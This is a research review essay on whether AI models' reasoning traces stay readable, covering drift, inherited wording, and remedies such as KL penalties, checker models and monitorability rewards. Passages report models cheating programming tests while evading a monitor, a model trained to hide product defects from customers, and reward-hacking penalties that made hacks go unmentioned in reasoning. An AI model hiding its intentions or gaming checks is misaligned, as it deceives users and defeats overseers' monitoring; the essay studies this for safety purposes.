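In April 2026, 1a3orn examined DeepSeek V3.2, a good candidate for compressed reasoning because DeepSeek had trained it with a length penalty. The model had to work out the order of events named after animals. Its thoughts began in fairly complete sentences and became terser as they went on. It used "is", "are" and other forms of "to be" less often, and increasingly left out the space after punctuation.

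V3.2 also shortened the animals' names, but this saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each, as are "Ct" and "Bd". A later passage that used the abbreviations was 92 tokens long, and it dropped to 89 when 1a3orn wrote the names out in full and changed nothing else.

Common words often have a token of their own, while an unusual string of letters may need several. A person who writes "Dg" saves a letter, but V3.2 uses an extra token. The abbreviations therefore look like an imitation of human notes.

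Typing errors support the same conclusion. V3.2 sometimes puts Chinese words into English thoughts, usually ones that make sense, such as the word for "at least". It once wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, which means roughly "don't know either". The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*, and people often type Chinese by spelling out the sounds and picking a character, so they can easily pick the wrong one. V3.2 almost certainly learned the error from text that people had typed. 1a3orn suggests that the source was quick notes by bilingual people, though any casual Chinese writing could contain the same mistake.

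The token counts are good evidence that the abbreviations don't come from efficient compression. Compression could still explain the missing verbs, because dropping "is" does save a token. A length penalty could also favor note-taking as a whole. If dropping small words saved 200 tokens in a long thought and abbreviations added 30, the notes would still be 170 tokens shorter, and the abbreviations could appear as part of that style. The penalty would then explain why V3.2 takes notes, but their form would come from human writing.

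The analysis also provides little evidence about drift. Drift is a change over the course of training, but V3.2 became terser within a single thought, and 1a3orn did not compare it with an earlier checkpoint. Words that come from human language may also have lost their human meaning, as the English word "punk" did among the translation agents. 1a3orn accepts that language could drift without becoming more efficient and thinks this is unlikely, but did not argue against it in the analysis.

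1a3orn argues more broadly that people rarely, if ever, invent a language to solve a problem that isn't about language. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. The inventors of calculus added notation to the languages they already had. Critics replied that people must keep talking to one another, which keeps their language stable, while a chain of thought has no such audience. They also pointed out that specialists invent a lot of jargon.

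*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that models generally reason worse in encodings that are rare in pretraining data. This is one more reason to expect a model's thoughts to move away from familiar text gradually rather than switch suddenly to a cipher.

### Where "wait" came from

Models with a published training history allow a more direct test of inherited style. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. They studied 18 models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 began to write "wait" regularly. Of 14 similar base models that developers fine-tuned on other models' reasoning,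 13 began to use it regularly.

The table shows how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens in some of these models. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining when developers train the model on more carefully chosen data. For OLMo 3, this data included examples of reasoning.

| Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | reinforcement learning | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
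| OLMo 3 7B | mid-training | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | reinforcement learning from the base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B | reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, fine-tuned on 512 examples with "wait" | reinforcement learning | 7.52 | 0 |

The word "wait" nearly always came from data, but how its use changed after that depended on how the model was trained. It became slightly rarer when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of reinforcement learning.

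As "Wait" became more common in OLMo 3's original run from the base model, the share of uses written with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and the sentences it opened shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. To test whether the word's function had changed along with its form, the team gave the model partial solutions, half of them with an arithmetic error added. "Wait" followed 73.7% of the solutions with an error, up from 47.1% before training, and 25.4% of the correct ones, up from 19.9%. The team had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors, but it became 2.9 times as likely after an error as after a correct step, compared with 2.4 times before training.

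This supports inherited style as an explanation for where a model's words come from, and shows that rewards can still change how the model uses them. But "wait" is an ordinary word with an obvious use in reasoning, and "vantage" or "overshadow" may have entered o3's thoughts differently. Outside researchers can't check because OpenAI has not released the training data or early checkpoints.

### Readable by default, or through hidden training?

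nostalgebraist argues that o3 is an outlier. Many other developers' models write thoughts much closer to ordinary English, including some that are more capable than o3 and some that probably received far more reinforcement learning. If rewarding correct answers normally led to language like o3's, other developers should have got there with a simple recipe and little concern for readability. R1-Zero came close to that recipe, and nostalgebraist finds even its thoughts much more readable than o3's.

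Schoen replied that we don't know what those developers did. A company can reward readable thoughts, or fine-tune a model on them, without saying so. Until it describes its training, its models' readable thoughts are not evidence of what happens by default. He also noted that DeepSeek had to fix R1-Zero's thoughts before releasing R1.

Much of the argument was about Claude. Schoen had long suspected that Anthropic's training put pressure on Claude's thoughts, because they were so friendly and complete. They lacked even the minor word-dropping that a length penalty should produce, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining".

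nostalgebraist pointed out that, according to Anthropic, it had stopped rewarding thoughts directly by Claude 4.5, though it still fine-tuned new models on the thoughts of earlier ones before reinforcement learning. If unrewarded thoughts always became unreadable, the newer models should have been harder to follow than the older ones, and they were not. Fine-tuning on readable thoughts might have protected them.

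This argument became weaker when it emerged that the grader had accidentally received the thoughts in some training episodes of several recent Claude models. Schoen took this as evidence for his explanation, since training pressure had been present after all. nostalgebraist doubted that the accident had made the thoughts much more readable, because the grader had no instructions about what to do with them. Training on thoughts evidently doesn't always make them clearer, since OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned o3 on thoughts during safety training and o3's thoughts became less readable, which surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist.

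nostalgebraist also objected that Schoen's position seemed to rule nothing out. Unreadable thoughts would count as default drift, and readable ones as a sign of hidden training. This is a fair criticism, but a "good starting point" can be just as flexible if people identify it only after seeing how the thoughts turned out.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often OLMo 3 used the word "wait" after extensive fine-tuning, but it eliminated the word from the output of the small Qwen model, which had seen only 512 examples. Perhaps a style is more likely to survive reinforcement learning if the model has learned it thoroughly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in other ways, including the model and the training recipe, but it makes nostalgebraist's account of Claude a little more plausible.

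### Style passed from one model to the next

1a3orn thinks that if developers train a new model on its predecessor's strange thoughts, the new model will probably write strange thoughts. This could explain why the excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain words that o3 often used, such as "marinade" and "illusions". 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's thoughts. Another participant suggested that the models may simply share a base model, and asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the strange thoughts first.

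If the GPT-5 models got their vocabulary from o3, or from the same base model, then finding "illusions" in all three is evidence about only one training history. 1a3orn saw only two independent sources of evidence for language this strange, o3's family and Jose's measurements, and Jose has since accepted that faulty hosting contaminated his results for R1. 1a3orn had also suspected that the published examples were rare and hand-picked, but conceded that the odd words were very common after the other participant noted that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's thoughts as in web text.

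Open models give clearer examples of inheritance. One model that NVIDIA fine-tuned on reasoning data hardly ever writes "wait". According to Kou and colleagues, it begins sentences with "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens and with "perhaps" 28 times. Models therefore seem to copy the particular verbal habits in their training text.

*CWM* (2025), a report on Meta's open programming model, describes how such habits could carry over between versions. The team trained a model with reinforcement learning on software problems and collected its successful attempts. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint, fine-tuned it on those attempts and repeated the process. Over the rounds, the fine-tuned model's success rate on a standard test rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. The team selected attempts that passed all the tests without tool-use errors, partly to remove bad habits left by reinforcement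 learning, but an attempt with a strange phrase in its reasoning would still pass that filter.

### How useless words can spread

*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, a forum essay, offers a simple version of the residue explanation, which its author calls very speculative. It proposes that the reward depends only on the answer, but the update strengthens the whole sequence, including any strange words in the thought. As the model improves, it earns more reward, so training reinforces the strange words more and more.

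The last step is wrong for the methods discussed here, because the learning rule subtracts the average reward. A model that succeeds 90% of the time doesn't strengthen its words more than one that succeeds 50% of the time. Also, as with the choice between English and Ukrainian, the average push towards a stray word is proportional to the difference the word makes to the chance of success. If it makes no difference, the average push is zero, because failed thoughts that contain the word weaken it as much as successful ones strengthen it.

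Useless words can still become more common in two ways. First, they can appear by chance in a successful attempt. If one of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward is −0.75, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 1.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then strongly reinforces any gibberish in the successful attempt. Such accidents cancel out over enough attempts, but a real run is finite, and without a KL penalty nothing in the reward pulls the model's wording back afterwards. Second, a word that helps in one kind of problem may also become more common in others, where it is useless.

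*CWM* describes something close to this, and Schoen cited it in the discussion as evidence from a company other than OpenAI. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could increase, especially on software problems, as training reinforced some successful attempts that contained it. Attempts at software problems could have up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, with a single reward at the end, so a short burst of nonsense might do no harm and still be reinforced along with the rest of the attempt. The team used no KL penalty.

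The team stopped the increase by discarding any attempt that contained a token both rare in the vocabulary and very improbable at that point. The threshold for improbability was a log-probability of −log(128,256) − 2, or a probability of about one in 950,000.

nostalgebraist accepted this as some evidence that training can reinforce gibberish, but didn't see how it explained why some companies' models are more readable than others. It is also weak evidence that meanings drift. The team describes gibberish as a run of improbable tokens, which sounds more like a breakdown in sampling than a new vocabulary. Their filter would not catch an established habit. Once a model regularly writes "overshadow" in some context, the word is no longer improbable there.

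nostalgebraist tried asking o3 to explain a string of its own favorite words. It tried reading them as an acronym and a cipher, failed, and fell into writing the same 14-word sequence 14 times. This fits the residue explanation, at least for the repetitions. Schoen doubted that the test could show whether the words are useful, because o3 might treat words in a user's message differently from the same words in its thoughts.

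### Runs that drift apart

Schoen's explanation needs evidence that drift happens in ordinary training, not just in a few unusual models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller first prove that a reward for correct answers allows unlimited drift. They imagine a model that always writes the least humanlike thought possible and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the expected reward, but can move the language arbitrarily far from human usage. Like the earlier symmetry argument, the proof shows only that the reward permits drift, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

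They then trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning for each. They measured legibility much as Roytburg and colleagues had, with other small models as readers. But they hid the question from the readers and asked them to guess the writer's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

For Llama and Gemma, a model from Google, thoughts were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Its accuracy was about 61% before reinforcement learning and 79% after, counting correct answers even when it rambled on afterwards. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so they had more to learn. The researchers suggest that a model searching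 for new ways to solve problems also picks up new ways of writing.

This is plausible, but a comparison of three models can't separate the effect of a task's novelty from other differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The fine-tuned models had also learned to imitate clear human solutions, so part of the gap may exist because fine-tuning made thoughts clearer. Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong, and muddled reasoning is hard to follow even in plain English. But the gap persisted when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so accuracy can't fully explain it.

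The most informative test swapped thoughts between runs. For both Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs had more trouble following one another's thoughts than the fine-tuned models did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If certain odd phrases were especially efficient, runs with the same starting model and the same problems should tend to discover the same ones. Chance therefore explains the different directions better than efficiency does, whether the drift produced useless residue or a shift in meaning that the model goes on to use.

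### What each explanation implies for predictive rewards

Default drift would also apply to thoughts rewarded only for prediction, at least where the reader changes with the writer. The Quiet-STaR and RLP runs would then be too short to show the problem. We would expect private meanings to build up over longer training and to differ between runs.

If thoughts take their style mainly from the starting model, the choice of that model may matter more than the choice of reward. A model trained only on web pages should write thoughts that resemble web pages, as Quiet-STaR's mostly did. One trained on many reasoning examples should write "wait" and talk through its next step. This is easy to check with OLMo 3's published checkpoints, because a predictive reward should produce thoughts containing "wait" only if it is applied after mid-training.

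Residue should be less of a problem where it makes predictions worse. Suppose a stray phrase lowers the probability of "shop" from 0.50 to 0.48. A predictive reward immediately drops by 0.041. An exact-match reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it would take about 1,250 attempts with the phrase and as many without it before the expected difference was as large as its standard error. But a harmless phrase can survive under either reward, as the placeholder text did in Gurung and Lapata's story plans.

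Compression should be weakest of all, since a purely predictive reward doesn't penalize length. Any pressure to be brief would have to come from a token limit or from thoughts that make the prediction worse. Even a tight limit doesn't always produce shorthand, since the Wikipedia summary that Viteri and colleagues print is in full sentences.

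## Up to December 2026: ways to keep thoughts readable, and what each one costs

Every remedy for drift holds something fixed while the rest of the model trains, and the language can still change in ways the remedy doesn't constrain. A KL penalty, for example, limits changes in the writer's word probabilities but can't directly detect a change in what a word means.

Developers can also choose which text the penalty covers. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small Qwen models to imitate a stronger model's actions in long tasks, leaving the space for thoughts empty. A KL loss on text the small model had written kept it close to its starting point. When allowed to think after training, the model reasoned in its own style but acted like its teacher. On AppWorld, a test of completing tasks in simulated apps, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7% to 18%. Adding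 short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty thought raised this to 35%. A model can therefore learn new behavior without copying another model's odd thoughts, but leaving out the teacher's reasoning entirely lowers accuracy considerably.

Supervised fine-tuning on readable examples resets a model's style but doesn't keep it from changing afterward. The small Qwen model, for example, stopped using the word "wait". Seeded iterated learning and DeepSeek's language-consistency reward continue to influence style throughout training.

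A reader that doesn't learn along with the writer protects the meaning of thoughts more directly, but it can't learn to use those thoughts better. Mean accuracy was 4.6 points lower when Viteri and colleagues stopped training their reader directly.

### A weaker model as the checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried using a reader much weaker than the writer. They first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. This happened despite a small KL penalty.

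The team measured the damage by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid. The contractors could do this reliably with solutions from before training, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The decline was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The team's remedy trains a small checker and a large writer in turns:

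1. Train the checker to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. Train the writer in two roles, which the prompt assigns. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the checker, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the checker's training data, restart both models from their original weights and repeat.

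The sneaky role prevents the checker from relying on a confident style. Over the rounds, the sneaky writer's errors became subtler and the checker became harder to fool.

In the helpful role, a solution that the checker scores above average gains the difference as reward if it is correct and loses that amount if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, even if it is correct. A correct solution that is hard to check can therefore get a lower reward than a wrong one that scores just above average, which probably explains part of the lost accuracy. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. The team suspects that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the checker tell the roles apart without learning to find mistakes.

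By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful writer's solutions as well as those from before training. The writer was much more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The method worked when the checker was smaller than the writer and had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/63 of the writer's training computation. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced a weak writer that was hard to follow. With a checker as large as the writer, the writer was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these failures. They also think that a very small checker may be unable to verify anything, and that a writer can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker its own size.

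This is the best evidence that writing for a weaker model also helps people, though it concerns solutions to school problems, not private thoughts. The team suggests that a model could reason separately and then write a solution for checking. That might avoid the loss of accuracy, but nothing would keep the thoughts themselves readable.

The same idea could be applied to a predictive reward by having a small, separately trained model predict the text using the thought. The results on model size suggest a limit here too, because if the small model is too weak to use a good thought, that thought would earn no more reward than a bad one.

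### Rewarding thoughts that reveal the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. They do this in a separate stage after other training, with no correct answers and no monitor, which here means a model that reads thoughts to detect bad behavior. For a prompt x, the model samples n thoughts, each followed by an output o. The reward for thought i is

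r(Tᵢ) = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, Tᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, Tₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own thought. The second uses its average probability across all the thoughts for that prompt. This is close to the predictive reward, with the model's output in place of a document's next words.

Suppose a model samples two thoughts about Anna, and the output "shop", counted as one token, has a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second, for an average of 0.5. If the model writes the first thought and then "shop", the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. If "shop" has a probability of 0.9 after both thoughts, the reward is zero, because the thought adds no information about the output beyond what was in the prompt. Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the mutual information between thought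 and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Two further parts shape the training. The team caps the rewards for each prompt at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative thoughts even more so. They also limit how far the outputs that follow a given thought can move from those of the model before this stage. Their measure of the change is the χ² divergence,

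χ² = Σ π(o | x, T)² / π_ref(o | x, T) − 1

with the sum over possible outputs. The limit, ε, was between 0.4 and 1 in the main experiments. Training automatically puts more weight on the divergence when the model exceeds the limit and less when it stays below.

### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose thoughts earlier training had made less useful to a monitor.

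The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which the team trained for 200 steps to write shorter thoughts. Another model graded its thoughts from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage, following Emmons and colleagues. The combined score on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The new stage recovered 56.3% of that drop while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. Recovery was 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and only 23.6% on AIME mathematics problems.

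The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the team had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. It usually cheated by writing code that passed these tests but failed hidden ones, and its thoughts rarely revealed this. The table compares the results with and without the limit on outputs.

| Training | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheating the monitor detects | False alarms |
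|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative thoughts only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the limit on outputs (ε = 0.4) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Without it, cheating was even rarer, but about two-thirds of the programs counted as neither cheating nor working, probably because they failed even the visible tests. The limit therefore preserved much of the model's ability to program.

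The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B in a customer support role. It had learned from made-up documents to conceal product defects, and from others that a monitor would read its thoughts and that detection could lead to a shutdown. Before the new stage, it denied real defects in 55.6% of attempts and disclosed them in 17.3%. Afterward, it denied them in 24.5% and disclosed them in 74.6%. The share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

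The reward includes no term for working code or honesty. A thought becomes more informative if the model states a plan that it used to hide, or if it switches to a different plan that it states openly. Anwar and colleagues call these routes revelation and replacement, and the reward does not inherently favor either. Much of the improvement in programming came from replacement. This was fortunate, but the same reward could move another model towards worse behavior that is easy to read.

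### Could this reward produce a private code?

A reward for mutual information alone could also be earned with a private code, by the same symmetry argument as for the predictive reward. A model could even write "blue" before every "yes" and "green" before every "no". *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, explains that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may be unable to extract information that the thought contains.

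The limit on outputs makes it hard for the model to adopt new codes. Suppose that after the thought "Anna needs Tuesday", the model gives "shop" a probability of 0.01 before this stage of training and 0.50 after it. If we treat all other outputs as one alternative, the χ² divergence is 24.25, far above the team's limits. The KL divergence for the same change is only 1.61. Anwar and colleagues limited outputs given the thought because a limit only on how often each output occurs overall would have let the model change what its thoughts meant without changing those frequencies.

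The limit still allows some use of a code. If it applies to the average over all thoughts, a code that appears in one thought in a hundred adds only 0.24 to the divergence, and the team clips extreme probability ratios, which would lower this further. The limit also doesn't restrict which thoughts the model writes. If an unreadable string already leads the original model to a particular output, the trained model can use that string without adding to the divergence. A frozen reader has the same weakness.

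The programming model provides some direct evidence that its thoughts did not become a private language. The team took the versions from before and after this stage and combined thoughts from one with code written by the other. Most of the improvement came from thoughts that the earlier version could also have turned into working code, and changing which version wrote the code after a given thought made little difference. If the later version had developed a private language, the earlier one would not have understood it, and the improvement would have depended mostly on which version wrote the code.

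Training also made the thoughts more informative to other models. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on three sets of harmful requests and asked GPT-4.1 nano to predict from part of a thought whether the reply would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one set and by 3 to 5 points on the others. A Qwen model given the same task improved by 5 to 11 points. These gains are hard to explain if the thoughts were in a code that only the trained model understood. But the two models only had to predict whether the reply would be safe, so the rest of the thought could still have been obscure.

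The clearest drawback is longer thoughts. On ethical judgments, a smaller GPT-OSS model's thoughts grew from an average of 32.7 sentences to 61.4. The share of thoughts containing a passage that clearly affected the final answer rose only from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on how to measure what monitors can detect, found that longer thoughts are typically easier to monitor, so some of the gains may come from length. In a summary of their work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that thoughts and outputs became more consistent across their experiments. Longer text alone would not guarantee that.

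Adding the same limit to a predictive reward on ordinary documents would be harder, because the reader is supposed to change its predictions as it learns from the text, and limiting those changes could slow that learning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' KL penalty may have had a similar effect on proofs.

### A penalty on what thoughts admit

Developers could instead have a grader read each thought and reward it for being clear, or penalize it for revealing bad behavior. Google did the second by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), by Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, describes a training run that applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

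Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a small training run that penalized thoughts and was not part of any released model. Wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its thoughts rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

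Despite the fall of 61%, most hacks still appeared in the thoughts, but the model apparently used fewer of the telltale words. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the thoughts would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46.

Suppose passing a test earns a reward of 1, and mentioning cheating in a thought reduces the reward by 0.5. Cheating silently then earns 1, cheating openly earns 0.5, and honest attempts that pass 30% of the time earn an average of 0.3, so the learning rule favors silent cheating. The model's thoughts could be in clear English in all three cases, and a legibility grader might give them all full marks.

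Rewarding clarity directly also risks making thoughts less informative as they become more readable. A grader can penalize a confusing sentence, but it often can't detect a missing one. A model can therefore raise its score by writing a neat account of its reasoning that leaves out the messy parts.

Grading thoughts doesn't always do harm. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that adding a monitor of thoughts to the reward improved behavior under light pressure but taught models to hide their intentions under heavy pressure. It is hard to know how much pressure is too much. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the thoughts of several released models, but saw no clear harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* objected that the effect on the grader could be too small to detect and still do substantial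 damage over a very large training run.

Hiding thoughts from the grader helps keep them readable, but doesn't fully protect them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways a penalty on outputs alone can change thoughts. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking thoughts too. Second, because safe-looking thoughts make safe-looking outputs more likely, the reward reinforces those thoughts. The paper's two countermeasures improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training, so protecting thoughts doesn't always reduce accuracy.

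### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it constrains | What it can miss | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on thoughts | the writer's word probabilities | a common word with a new meaning | 0.7 to 0.8 points for RLP, possibly by chance; worse predictions of proofs |
| Imitating readable examples first | style at the start of training | any change after that | DeepSeek's comparison does not isolate it |
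| Seeded iterated learning | habits that a copy can learn quickly | errors in rare words | no loss in the translation game, but repeated retraining |
| Language-consistency reward | the language of each word | changed meanings, shorthand | slightly lower programming scores for DeepSeek; 9.4 points for Huang and colleagues, who also used a prompt |
| Reader that does not learn with the writer | what a thought means to that reader | fragments, mixed languages, quirks of the reader | 4.6 points for Viteri and colleagues, whose reader still changed indirectly |
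| Weaker checker | whether a small model can judge a solution | private thoughts before the solution | lower accuracy than training for correctness alone (Kirchner and colleagues) |
| Reward for informative thoughts, with a limit on outputs | which outputs follow a given thought | rare codes, strings the original model already responds to | thoughts up to about twice as long, changed behavior (Anwar and colleagues) |
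| Grading the text of thoughts | what a thought says and how it looks | omissions | silent share of hacks up from 11.2% to 36.4% with a penalty on shortcuts (Google) |

The drawbacks come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The third column is more useful for choosing which remedies to combine. For instance, a KL penalty discourages strange strings that a separate reader would accept, and the reader gives no reward for new meanings that the penalty would miss. The language model and visual grounding complemented each other in a similar way in the translation game.

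### When a model needs its thoughts less

These remedies matter only if a model reasons in its thoughts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many organizations, explains why it often has to. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a token, so a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through written text.

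In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied how monitorability changes during a model's development in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models solve problems without writing thoughts, and how well they can control what their thoughts look like. A model that scores high on either could be harder to monitor, though the team calls both measures imperfect.

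Pretraining affected the first measure. Models with lower perplexity could do more without thoughts, and some changes in architecture also let models do more without them. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and how much a model can do without thoughts.

This is awkward for predictive rewards because they are meant to improve prediction, and the better a model predicts without thoughts, the less its thoughts can add. The thoughts might then get shorter, as they did on proofs, or remain as text that no longer affects the predictions much. Either could happen without any change in what the words mean.

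Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text affected the second measure, and both could increase a model's control over its thoughts. Earlier results had suggested that reinforcement learning reduces this control. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether 13 models could follow instructions about their thinking, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among the leading models, the best followed the instructions in 15.4% of cases and the worst in 0.1%. For one version of OLMo 3, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

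Both findings can be true if the effect depends on the model and its training data. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a similar dependence in a related measure. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could make thoughts easier to monitor, but training on very hard problems brought almost no gain, and allowing longer contexts during training could reduce it.

Given the result on model-generated text, imitation may have a drawback. Developers who want readable thoughts often fine-tune a new model on examples that an earlier model wrote. If this also makes the new model better at controlling its thoughts, a clear style would be weaker evidence that those thoughts show its actual reasoning. Someone could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on human-written examples and another on model-written examples of similar clarity, then giving both copies the instructions from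 OpenAI's March tests.

OpenAI's team concludes that thoughts will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers already saw this in OpenAI's Astra, which they said reasons less in visible text. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times and so can do more work before it writes each token. A KL penalty or a legibility grader would not move that work back into words. If thoughts are rewarded for revealing the output, an irrelevant thought earns no reward, and if the document is hidden from the reader, as Viteri and colleagues did, the reader has only the thoughts to use. But a model can satisfy both conditions by working out the answer silently and then writing it in its thoughts.
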